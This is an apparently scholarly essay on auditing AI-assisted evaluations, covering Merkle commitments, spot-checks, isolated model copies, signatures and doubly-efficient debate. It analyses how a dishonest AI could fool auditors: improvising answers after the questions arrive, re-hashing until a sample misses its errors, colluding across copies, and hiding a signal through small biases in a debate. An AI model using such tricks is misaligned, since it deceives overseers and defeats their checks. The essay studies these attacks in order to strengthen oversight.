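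A human judge can't serve as the oracle, because an expert can't judge a point between two studies or a study that is "seven parts randomised". Neither describes a possible study. The expert's 1,000 judgements have a polynomial extension, but calculating its value at a random point takes all of them, so the protocol's single oracle query would require 1,000 human judgements.

### What a program can check

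Some parts of a review don't need human judgement. A program can recalculate a confidence interval from a study's published figures, or check that the numbers of patients in each group add up. The classical proof systems apply to these parts because the rule for checking them is a formula.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, develop the theory of self-proving models, which try to prove each answer to a verifier. The verifier is an algorithm that people write by hand for one kind of question. For example, if a model claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it can add that

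$$6 = 3\times 30 - 1\times 84.$$

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

The verifier's soundness applies to each answer and holds against every possible model, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works. An accuracy score can't give this assurance, because a model that scores 90% on algebra questions may still be wrong about the user's question. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. If the verifier accepts a model's answers on a fraction β of questions, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then the model is correct on at least β − s of the questions. With β = 95% and s = 1%, that is 94%, and the user can see which answers lack a valid proof.

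Amit and colleagues count systems that write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, as special cases of their framework. They distinguish these from models that explain their answers in ordinary language, because no algorithm with a proven guarantee checks such explanations.

Two recent proposals apply similar methods to AI systems. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) uses algebraic proofs to show that an output came from running an agreed language model. In the drug review, such a proof could show that the agreed model produced the word "sound" when given study 412 and that nobody altered the result afterwards, but not that the study is sound.

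*Training Witnesses* (2026) concerns the record of how a developer trained a model. Each training step is a fixed calculation that turns the model's current state and a batch of data into the next state, so a step is invalid if the recorded next state differs from the calculation's result. The paper argues that a developer can't break the continuity of this record in only a few places. The drug review lacks this property, which is available here because a computer can recalculate any step.

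Formalisation helps a mixed evaluation mainly by leaving fewer judgements to people. If a program can completely settle 800 of the 1,000 studies, a decisive lie must be among the other 200, and an auditor who knows which 200 has to reread 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Under the strict rule, the auditor still has to check nearly all the remaining human judgements, but there are only a fifth as many.

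Someone also has to translate the prose into a form that the program can use. Part of this work is writing the rule, such as "a study is sound only if fewer than 10% of patients dropped out". The evaluator writes the rule once and applies it to every study, so several experts can spend a week arguing over whether it captures what they mean by "sound". Similarly, after Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

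The other part is extracting the data from each study, which is harder to audit because it happens 1,000 times. If the AI records that 4% of patients dropped out of study 412 when the figure in the text is 24%, the program will apply the rule to the wrong number. To have a 95% chance of finding that error, the auditor has to check 950 of the extracted figures, but looking up a figure takes minutes, whereas judging a whole study may take hours. If researchers published their figures in machine-readable form and signed them, the program could read them directly, without giving the AI a chance to change them.

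## Must the transcript be fixed before the sample is drawn?

Every audit described so far assumes that the AI's record stays the same while the auditor reads it. A saved file does stay the same, but a language model can compose its answer after it receives the auditor's question, in which case a few random checks prove very little.

The running verdicts in the drug review make this easy to see. One check at a random point r exposed the AI's false step at least 98% of the time, but only because the AI had to write out its tables in advance. Suppose the AI now writes nothing and waits. The verifier picks r = 40,000 and asks for P(r), V(r), V(r − 1) and Q(r). The AI makes up the first three numbers and works out the fourth:

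$$Q(r) = \frac{V(r)-V(r-1)\,P(r)}{Z(r)}.$$

The equation holds, so the check passes. The AI can do the same at any other point, except that where Z(r) is zero, it instead sets V(r) equal to V(r − 1)P(r). The 98% doesn't apply here because it came from counting the points at which two different polynomials can agree, and the AI made up four numbers for one question without using any polynomials.

The same trick works in ordinary language. Suppose the AI falsely claims that one of the two transit designs costs less, and the auditor asks to see one random step of the tree behind this claim. If the auditor picks the comparison of maintenance costs, the AI writes two sub-answers from which the comparison follows. If the auditor picks a question at the bottom, such as the price of a similar project, the AI looks it up and answers correctly. Whichever step the auditor picks passes a local check,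 because the AI never has to write out the whole tree, in which the steps would contradict one another.

A plain vote offers some protection even without a record. If only 300 of the 1,000 studies are sound, an AI that answers truthfully about 60 random ones will call about 18 of them sound, and the expert won't believe that most studies are. But the expert can't use a sample this way to estimate a conclusion that rests on several layers of sub-answers.

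### Ten hashes per study

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to get the whole record before choosing what to check. For 1,000 one-word judgements, this is enough. If the record is too long to send, or the prover doesn't want to hand it over, the auditor can instead get a commitment, a short string that binds the prover to the record.

The usual commitment is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody knows a practical method of finding two texts with the same hash. In the drug review, the audit would go as follows:

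1. The AI writes an entry for each study with its number, the judgement and the reasons. It adds 24 blank entries to make 1,024 and hashes each one.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of this, one hash is left, called the root.
3. It sends the auditor the verdict and the root.
4. Only now does the auditor draw 60 studies at random and tell the AI which ones they are.
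5. For each of these studies, the AI sends the entry and ten hashes, with which the auditor recalculates the root. If the result matches, the expert rereads the study and checks the judgement.

For study 412, the auditor hashes the entry and combines the result with the hash of entry 411. The auditor then combines the hash for that pair with the hash covering entries 409 and 410, then with the one for 413 to 416, then 401 to 408, and so on. The tenth and last hash covers entries 513 to 1,024, and combining it with the running result gives the root. All 60 openings together need at most 600 hashes, or about 19 kilobytes. A record with a million entries needs twenty hashes per opening.

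Suppose the AI committed to "sound" for study 412 but tries to show "flawed" instead after learning that the expert will reread it. It would need ten hashes that lead from the new entry to the old root. Somewhere on that path, two different inputs would then have the same hash, and the hash function makes such a pair impractical to find.

The commitment fixes false entries along with true ones. If the AI wrote one false judgement before it sent the root, 60 random checks still miss it 94% of the time. The AI could also put random bytes in place of the hash of an entry it wants to hide and later report that the file is damaged, so the auditor has to count any entry the AI can't open as a failed check.

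Opening 60 entries also doesn't show that the verdict follows from the record. The AI could commit to 1,000 correct judgements and announce a verdict that contradicts them. Unless a computer reads the full file and reruns the decision rule, the auditor also needs the separate proof that Chen and colleagues use for this step. That proof must show that the prover "knows" a complete record that matches the root and leads to the verdict. This means that an efficient procedure could extract such a record from any prover that passes.

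### Auditing a hundred million calculations

Researchers worked out this kind of audit for grid computing, in which a supervisor sends parts of a huge calculation to outside computers. *Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) considers a participant who must evaluate a function on every input in a list but returns only the interesting results. The supervisor wants to know whether the participant did all the work. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes their solution as sampling based on a commitment, in which the supervisor picks a few inputs at random and recalculates them.

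Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, give the example of a client who pays $200 to have others score 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together, and wants to see the best 100. A lazy participant could score half of them and return the best 100 of those. In a larger test with 10 billion scores, sending every score to the supervisor would have taken 20 gigabytes. Using a hash tree and 1,000 samples cut this to 0.53 megabytes, and the supervisor repeated only one calculation in 10 million.

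Sampling works well against lazy participants because they have to skip a lot of work to save much money. Skipping 1% of the client's job saves about $2, and 1,000 random checks miss the gap about once in 23,000 audits. Sampling works poorly against a participant who wants to hide one promising molecule. Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, allows for cheaters who suppress valuable results in this way. Such a cheater needs to alter only one score in 10 billion, and 1,000 checks find it with a probability of one in 10 million. A dishonest AI that needs only one false judgement is like this second participant.

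Goodrich objects that the supervisor in such schemes has to redo some of the participants' work, which is a burden even for a computer and in AI oversight falls on a human expert. He mentions that probabilistically checkable proofs could prevent cheating but considers them too demanding for practical use. That is less true now, since Chen and colleagues report that short cryptographic proofs derived from this work are widely used. In an evaluation, however, these proofs can cover only the parts that a program can check.

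### Copies that can't compare notes

An auditor can also stop an AI from adapting its answers by asking each question to a separate copy. If the model runs with fixed weights, fixed instructions and no randomness, its answer to every possible question is settled before anyone asks, so the answers in effect form a very long string that nobody has written down. Within a single conversation, the answers wouldn't form a fixed string, because each could depend on the earlier questions. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's 1988 result that provers who can't communicate are equivalent to one fixed string rests on the same idea.

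Some checks need several answers at once, and a single copy of the AI that sees all the questions can make its answers consistent. Suppose that copies asked separately put the cost of a transit design at 40 million dollars for construction, 10 million for maintenance and 20 million for disruption, but give the total as 50 million. The auditor asks one copy for all four figures. To make them add up, this copy has to change at least one, for example by lowering disruption to zero. The auditor then asks a second copy for one of the four figures, chosen at random. The second copy can't see what the first was asked, so it gives its usual answer, and the two disagree with a probability of at least 1/4. Over ten rounds with fresh copies and fresh random choices, the AI has less than a 6% chance of avoiding a disagreement.

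This works only if the copies cannot pass information to one another, for example through shared memory, shared files or a shared log. The wording of a question must not reveal what the auditor is asking elsewhere, and the developer must not replace the model between questions. If the model's answers vary at random, two honest copies will sometimes disagree, so the auditor must either fix the random seed or decide how many disagreements to tolerate. A fresh copy also needs the same inputs as the step it is checking, because it may honestly disagree if it hasn't seen what the original answer was based on.

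The copies don't have to be independent in the statistical sense, and they won't be. They share their weights, so if the model is disposed to call study 412 sound, every copy will do so, and no comparison between them will reveal the lie. Separation prevents only the improvised kind of lie. (The next section covers debates in which one side can question such copies of the other.)

Grid computing had the same problem with human participants. Goodrich reports that SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien intelligence, sent every task to two participants and called in a third if they disagreed. Two cheaters who gave the same wrong answer would pass. In his own method, participants commit to their answers and then repeat one another's tasks in later rounds. This method can catch every cheater in three rounds of checks if at most 5% of the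 participants are colluding. It assumes that no participant who does their own tasks honestly will confirm someone else's false answer. Copies of a dishonest model can break this assumption by judging 999 studies correctly and all confirming the same false answer about study 412.

### Hiding the sample in a key

Committing to the transcript before the sample is drawn takes at least one exchange of messages. The single-message proof by Goldwasser and Kalai avoids this exchange by hiding the sample in a secret key beforehand, so the proof has to contain the sampled entries even though the prover doesn't know which they are.

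To achieve this, Goldwasser and Kalai use a batch argument, a short proof that a long list of statements is true. The verifier publishes a string, the public parameters, from which the prover builds the proof. While creating it, the verifier can secretly pick one statement and later use a private key to recover the evidence for that statement from the finished proof. Strings made for different statements look the same to the prover. Here, the prover hashes the whole computation, along with a table of all the oracle's answers, and proves that every step follows from the one before and that every table entry matches its step. The verifier uses the key to recover the hidden entries and puts those questions to the expert. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of solving large systems of linear equations with small random errors.

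If a false claim needs a fraction ε of wrong answers, each hidden check except possibly the last multiplies a cheating prover's chance of success by at most 1 − ε, apart from a negligible cryptographic error. The scheme makes as many as 2,560 checks at ε = 5% to lower that chance to about 1 in 10^57. By the same inequality, 60 hidden checks would bring the chance below 5%, as they do for a record the verifier can read directly.

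The guarantee covers a prover who sees the public parameters and then makes a claim, but not one who also learns whether earlier claims passed under the same key. A developer who submits many records and hears which ones fail could put a single wrong answer in each. A failure would show that the verifier reads that position, and the developer could eventually learn every position in the sample. The verifier should therefore use a new key for each record or keep the results secret. Other people also can't check the proof without the key, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

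### When everyone knows which votes count

A public procedure that let anyone check the proof would be more convenient, but Goldwasser and Kalai use a majority vote to rule this out. Their example shows how such a procedure fails when it has short public parameters, reads few votes and uses no randomness of its own.

Suppose a panel's 1,000 votes are all 1s. An honest prover produces a proof that the majority is 1, and the public procedure accepts it after reading 60 of the votes. Anyone can run the procedure to see which 60 it reads. Now suppose those 60 votes are still 1s but the other 940 are 0s. The same proof passes because the procedure reads the same values as before, even though the claim is now far from true. A written record supporting the claim would need at least 441 false votes, so a random sample of 60 would almost certainly include one.

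This argument has a gap because the votes must be fixed before anyone generates the public parameters, but the 60 positions may depend on those parameters. Goldwasser and Kalai fill it by preparing a different panel for every possible value of the parameters, which they can do because the parameters are shorter than the panels' names. After seeing the parameters, the cheating prover makes its claim about the matching panel. The procedure might also read votes on other panels, so Goldwasser and Kalai alter only a small fraction of the panels, which makes the procedure unlikely to detect the change.

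With ℓ checks, the attack succeeds with probability at least about 1/(4ℓ), which is 1 in 256 for 64 checks. Cryptographers regard a proof system with this weakness as broken, because they want the chance of fooling it to be negligible. The theorem doesn't by itself rule out a public procedure for an auditor who would be satisfied with 95%. But the simple version of the attack always works if the 60 positions are the same every time and the AI knows them, for example because the auditor always rereads every seventeenth study.

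The theorem also doesn't cover a public audit that uses fresh randomness. In the hash-tree audit, the auditor can draw the sample in front of everyone, because the record can no longer change.

### What a signature proves

Signing the answers removes the need for both robustness and oracle queries, and it also allows the proof to be public. In Goldwasser and Kalai's version, the expert signs each question together with its answer, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The AI then gives one short proof that it ran the computation correctly and had a valid signature for every answer it used, so the verifier doesn't need to see the 1,000 signatures.

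The proof has to show that the AI held the signatures, not just that they exist. Some string of bytes may well be a valid signature on "study 412 is sound" even if the expert never signed that statement. Signatures are secure because nobody without the secret key can find that string.

A signature proves who gave an answer, but not that the answer is right. If the expert misread study 412 and signed "sound", the false verdict still comes with a valid proof. The expert also still has to make all 1,000 judgements before the AI can use them.

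Goldwasser and Kalai assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't always do so. If the expert wrongly calls a flawed study sound 10% of the time, independently on each reading, an AI that submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one signed answer of "sound", and it can leave the other answers out of its proof. The expert should therefore sign only one answer per question and return that answer whenever the question is repeated. The question also has to identify the exact text, or the AI could reuse a signature for an older version of the study. For databases, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including a version number in the question.

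Signatures can also keep the evidence private, which random sampling can't, since the auditor has to see whatever the sample contains. Chiesa and colleagues describe an AI that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs only the conclusion, but a spot-check would reveal parts of the records. Ideally the check would be zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible for oracle-aided computations in general, even if the verifier may run for longer than the original computation. It is also impossible with debate. If both debaters have the records, the dishonest one can reveal them, and the impossibility still holds if only the honest debater has them.

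If a physician signs the medical judgements, the AI can prove that signed judgements support its conclusion without showing them to the employer. The physician still sees the records and has to keep the signing key safe.

### Freeze, then draw

For most audits of AI-assisted evaluations, these results mean that the evaluator should freeze the record before drawing the sample. The frozen record should include the verdict, the decision rule, the versions of the source documents, and every sub-question and sub-answer. An amplification tree that the AI regenerates on request isn't frozen unless the evaluator has fixed the model, its instructions and its random seed, and has confirmed that they reproduce the same tree. The developer should deposit the file or its root hash with someone else, because a developer who keeps the only copy can replace it.

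The randomness must come from a source that neither the AI nor its developer can predict or influence, such as dice that the auditor rolls after receiving the root. A seed in published audit code is unsuitable because the developer can run the code and see which entries it will select.

Some schemes avoid the exchange of messages by calculating the sample from the root itself. This is risky when the sample is small, because an AI can change a comma, recalculate the root and look at the new sample, repeating this until the sample misses every error. If 5% of the judgements are wrong, 60 checks miss them all 4.6% of the time, so the AI needs about 22 attempts on average, which a computer can make in seconds. With 2,560 checks, it would have practically no chance of succeeding.

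Rerunning the evaluation after failed audits can look honest but have the same effect more slowly. If the developer may rerun it whenever an audit fails, and 5% of the judgements in each record are wrong, the chance that at least one of 15 records passes is about 50%. The auditor should therefore list every record the developer submits and report the failures along with the pass.

The AI can still reinterpret a vague entry after the transcript is fixed. If the entry for study 412 reads "broadly sound given its aims", the AI can wait to see whether the expert objects and then explain that "broadly" allowed for the flaw. Each entry should therefore give a plain answer to a question whose terms the evaluator defined beforehand, so that the expert can mark it right or wrong without asking the AI what it meant.

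## Can an opposing debater replace the random sample?

If one of the 1,000 studies in the drug review has been judged falsely, the expert has to reread 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error. Suppose that a second AI, Bob, has also read all 1,000 studies and wins by showing that the first AI, Alice, got the verdict wrong. Bob points to study 412, the expert rereads it, and the audit is over after one check. In a review of a million studies, the expert would still need only one check, while random sampling would take 950,000.

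The same procedure works when Alice is honest. Bob must name a study, the expert rereads it and agrees with Alice, and Alice wins. That check alone gives almost no evidence about the other 999 studies. The expert can save 949 checks and still accept the whole review only by assuming that Bob read everything, wanted to win, and would have pointed to a real error if he could.

### Why the oracle does no harm here

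The lower bound for a single prover holds because a dishonest prover can send the same messages whether or not the expert considers study 412 flawed. Bob's messages differ, because he names study 412 if the expert considers it flawed and has no real error to name if the expert considers every study sound. He can tell the two cases apart because the debaters can also consult the oracle, which in a real debate means they can predict what the expert would say.

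A debate also needs no algebra. The earlier halving protocol let a coin decide which half of the computation to examine next. If Bob chooses instead, the chosen half always contains an error, and ten choices lead to a faulty step among 1,024. That step can be an ordinary question the expert can answer. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) shows that debates still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, whichever oracle the parties share, as long as the judge reads the whole debate.

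### Alice writes, Bob points, the judge checks

In the halving protocol, Alice has to describe the whole state of the computation at each midpoint, and the judge has to check that each description is valid. For a computation with a million steps and a gigabyte of memory, that means about 20 descriptions of a gigabyte each. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this with a simpler protocol:

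1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
2. Bob names one step that supposedly doesn't follow, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, consulting the oracle if necessary. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's verdict is false, at least one step is wrong given the entries before it. Bob can find such a step by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from Alice's. In the tree from the first section, Bob would point to the one faulty combining step, which random checks usually missed, and the judge would need to read only three words.

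This protocol uses cross-examination, a debate rule that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. It lets the debaters and the judge question isolated copies of a debater, like those in the previous section, and lets the judge read selected parts of the record. If the debater is a language model, a developer can run several copies or remove the earlier messages from the model's context before asking the next question.

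For a computation with T steps and oracle questions of length l, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these bounds:

| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for an honest debater | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Work for the judge | O(S log T), where S is the memory used | O(l log T) |
| Oracle queries by the judge | O(1) | O(1) |

The honest side always wins if the oracle gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. The original debate proposal allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. Here, an honest debater needs to do little more than run the computation once, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The paper calls this doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work.

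Alice can also propose the solution. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps college students learn, and have Alice devise a plan to find out, justify it and carry it out. Bob can then attack any step of the plan, the justification or the execution. The guarantee covers only arguments that people could have verified by reading every step, given enough time, so it doesn't help when Alice can't write such an argument for her conclusion.

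### When the expert's answer is a probability

Experts don't always agree with one another or with themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to an oracle that answers each question "yes" with some probability. Suppose Alice leaves a caffeine study out of the review because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate the probability that a human rater would see the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

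If Bob doesn't object, the debate needs a random answer that is "yes" with the probability Alice stated. Neither debater can be trusted to draw it alone, so a fresh copy of each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and record "yes" if the result is at most Alice's 0.75. If either number is truly random, so is the result, so a dishonest debater can't influence the draw.

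Alice could still lean slightly in one direction at every step, by too little for Bob to prove. Over T steps, shifts of about 1/T each could add up and change the verdict. The theorem therefore requires a computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for every input x and any other oracle O′,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\,\sup_z\left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

Here, M is the computation and z ranges over the possible questions. If each answer's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the verdict's probability changes by less than K percentage points. The judge then needs O(K²) oracle queries. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and taking the majority vote of about 65 repetitions raises this to 95%.

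Any computation with T steps satisfies the condition if K is about T, but this doesn't help because the judge would then need about T² queries. The theorem reduces the judge's work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It is most useful if K stays constant, since the number of queries then doesn't depend on the length of the record.

That number is very large with the constants printed in the paper. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

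$$r = 192\,d^2\log 100$$

samples when Bob objects. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. At one judgement a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 166 years. Alice's estimate must be within 1/600 of the raters' average, so if Alice says 75%, between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters have to agree.

Nobody optimised these constants. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, reduces the 19.9 million to 3.3 million without changing the protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean with somewhat different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt. Their theorem concerns how the number of judgements grows, so it isn't suited to deciding how many raters an evaluator should hire.

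K depends heavily on the decision rule. The values below follow from the definition for a review of 1,000 studies, and the sample sizes come from the printed formula.

| Decision rule and raters | K | Samples if Bob objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a random study and report its judgement | about 1 | 20 million |
| Majority vote, each study 70% likely to be called sound | about 4.2 | 350 million |
| Majority vote, each study about 50% likely to be called sound | about 25 | 12 billion |
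| Accept only if all are sound, and raters always call every study sound | 1,000 | 20 trillion |

An opponent therefore helps most under the strict rule when the expert is perfectly consistent. If the expert's answers vary, however, the theorem helps least under that rule. If the chance that each of 1,000 judgements comes out "sound" falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them do falls from 100% to about 37%.

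### Winning honestly with a hidden purpose

Alice can also use this tolerance without aiming for a false verdict. A correct verdict doesn't determine which of several valid arguments a debater will use. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who wins with a correct answer but chooses arguments that also serve a second purpose. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

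They analyse this in the protocol with probabilities. Alice wants to signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, so it makes all its estimates slightly too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". If this bias, Δ, is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a successful objection, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation itself would give. But the transcript reveals an amount of information about the hidden answer that grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it has revealed a substantial part of the answer. (This assumes that none of the steps is nearly certain to go one way.)

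For K = 1, the largest bias in this safe range is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that bias, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps and is less than 0.0002 in a 1,000-step review, so this channel matters mostly for very long records. A debater writing ordinary sentences has far more freedom than one reporting probabilities, and the theorem doesn't measure how much those sentences could reveal.

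As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object to a persistent bias over the last W steps. Averaging over 100 steps lets him detect a bias about ten times smaller, but the judge must then collect answers about all 100 steps. With this rule, an unbiased Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a steady bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins less than 1% of the time. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so Alice could evade the rule by alternating between overestimates and underestimates in a pattern that the intended reader knows.

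### Twenty bits, mostly an address

The earlier theorems count the judge's questions to the oracle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the bits the judge reads. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. The debate can be as long as necessary, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. There is no oracle, because everyone knows the function.

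To get a low count, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the function, where a gate combines two bits into one. Bob then names a faulty gate. The judge reads Bob's answer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which comes to

$$\log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

bits. For a circuit with a million gates, this is 23 bits, of which 20 are Bob's pointer. The judge reads only three bits of Alice's computation, so nearly all of the reading is to find out where to look. A person would read the pointer as "gate 412,007" and hardly count it as work.

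Alternatively, the debaters can walk down the circuit together, choosing a branch at each gate until they reach an input bit. The judge reads one bit per level and one more for the input. A tree that checks whether all 1,000 studies are sound has ten levels, so this takes 11 bits, compared with 13 when a debater names a gate.

The paper's main theorem is that, for an input of length n, the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all inputs of a given length. Any problem that debate can solve with a polynomial-time judge therefore has a debate in which the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits. In this debate, Alice also writes out the original judge's reasoning, and Bob points to a mistake in it.

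The paper gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but this is the lower bound, since telling a million positions apart takes 20 bits. The upper bound grows slowly with complexity. If the circuit has n² gates, the protocol takes 43 bits for the same input. Nobody knows how to prove that any specific problem in NP needs even log n + 6 bits. Such a proof would show that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best proven lower bound for problems in NP is about 5n.

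Letting the judge toss coins barely helps. Suppose that study 412 decides the verdict, and that Alice argues exactly as an honest debater would if it were sound, while Bob argues exactly as one would if it were flawed. The same transcript can then arise whether the study is sound or flawed, so the judge must look at the study itself. This is true for every study that could be decisive. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, chooses from fewer than 2^q possible positions. If q is below log n − 3, these cover less than an eighth of the n input bits. Even with random choices, such a judge is wrong more than a third of the time in the worst case. For a million-bit input, coins can lower the minimum number of bits the judge must read from 20 to no fewer than 17.

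### Random bits of a debate

Reading random bits of a debate is an older idea. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates choose the right format, a few random ones are enough to identify the winner with near certainty. Formally,

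$$\mathrm{PSPACE} = \mathrm{PCD}(\log n,\,1),$$

where the judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits of the debate. A true claim always passes if its defender plays well, and a false one passes with probability at most 1/2 if its opponent does. This is the PCP theorem with an opponent added, and it covers more problems, since PSPACE includes all of NP.

The format is much stricter than an ordinary debate. Both players encode each move with an error-correcting code similar to those used in probabilistically checkable proofs. After the last move, the player defending the claim adds a proof that either a judge who read the decoded moves would have accepted the claim, or the opponent didn't encode its moves properly. The judge checks random bits of the moves and of this proof.

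Encoding each move separately isn't enough, because a debate over a false claim might still be one altered move away from a debate the judge would accept. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* calls a debate stable if an honest opponent of a false claim can make it differ from every debate the judge would accept in a constant fraction of positions. This is the same gap as before, except that an opponent has to help create it. In the 1995 construction, each player roughly repeats all the earlier moves on every turn, which makes the debate much longer. Drucker instead uses codes designed for two-way conversations over noisy lines, so the debate is only slightly longer than the circuit for the original judge's decision.

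The constant number of bits in the 1995 model doesn't contradict the 2026 lower bound of about log n, because the two models count different bits. The 1995 model doesn't count the input bits the judge reads, and coin tosses choose the positions in the debate, so the judge doesn't need Bob's pointer. The judge can decide whether a million-bit input contains an odd number of 1s by reading the input and none of the debate. The 2026 model counts each bit the judge reads from the input or the pointer, so the same question takes about 20 bits.

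| Model | What counts | What doesn't count | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable debate (1995) | bits of the debate | the input, coin tosses | constant |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | questions to the oracle | reading the pointer and the question | constant if answers never vary |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | bits of the input and the debate | the debate's length, the debaters' work | about log n |

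Human oversight is closest to the 2023 model, because reading "study 412" takes a second and judging the study takes hours.

The 1995 theorem does not hold relative to a random oracle. Russell and Sundaram prove that, with probability 1, debates are then weaker than PSPACE if the judge reads at most n^k bits, for any fixed k. Such debates can't even decide every problem in NP. As in Fortnow's result about single proofs, the answer may depend on an oracle question longer than the n^k bits the judge can read. Cross-examination still works because it lets the judge read the one disputed question in full, however long it is. Similarly, an expert has to read all of study 412 to judge it, and reading a fixed number of random bits isn't enough.

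They also show that, without an oracle, a debate is just as powerful if the opponent chooses at random, but with almost every oracle it is weaker. *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, a follow-up by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, shows that debates in which one player makes only random moves also decide all of PSPACE with a constant number of bits. With an oracle, a debate against a random opponent is exactly as powerful as an ordinary interactive proof with one prover. When the judgements come from people, an opponent is useful only if its choices depend on what it knows about Alice's claims.

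### Letting Bob sample

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work but not the debaters'. If each claim in an argument rests on 99 sub-claims and the argument is ten levels deep, Alice would have to write out about 10^20 claims, and Bob would have to search them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

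Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob chooses one at random, Alice splits that one, and so on for d levels, until the expert judges the last sub-claim directly. Bob draws sub-claims that could change the conclusion more often than those that couldn't. To find the right probabilities, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight t and solves

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1$$

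for every set B of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. The minimum, ρ, is called the fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims that Alice answered wrongly form such a set, so they have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore lands on one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of ending at a false answer is at least

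$$\rho^{-d}.$$

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a wrong one, so ρ is about 4. With three levels like this, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 repetitions raise that chance to 95%. The full argument has 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom level.

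If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong answer is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50. The rules set a limit on ρ, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds it, even if she is right. So an honest Alice can win only if the claim has an argument whose steps all stay within the limit.

This can be very one-sided under the strict rule. The verdict "all 1,000 studies are sound" has ρ = 1,000, so no reasonable limit would permit it as a single step. The opposite verdict, "at least one study is flawed", has ρ = 1, because Alice can name the flawed studies and Bob needs to check only one of them. Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for much the same reason that Chen and colleagues gave for assuming robustness. Contracts are again an exception.

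The protocol improves on uniform sampling when the votes are uneven. In the earlier six-round tree of majority votes, one false judgement among 729 could reverse the verdict if every vote above it was split two to one. A uniform sample needed 693 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Bob looks only at the two votes that produced each majority, so ρ is 2 and a single debate succeeds with probability at least 1/64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, are therefore enough for the same 95% chance. If a computation is ε-robust in the sense of Chen and colleagues, ρ is at most about 1/ε, and Bob can still choose to sample uniformly.

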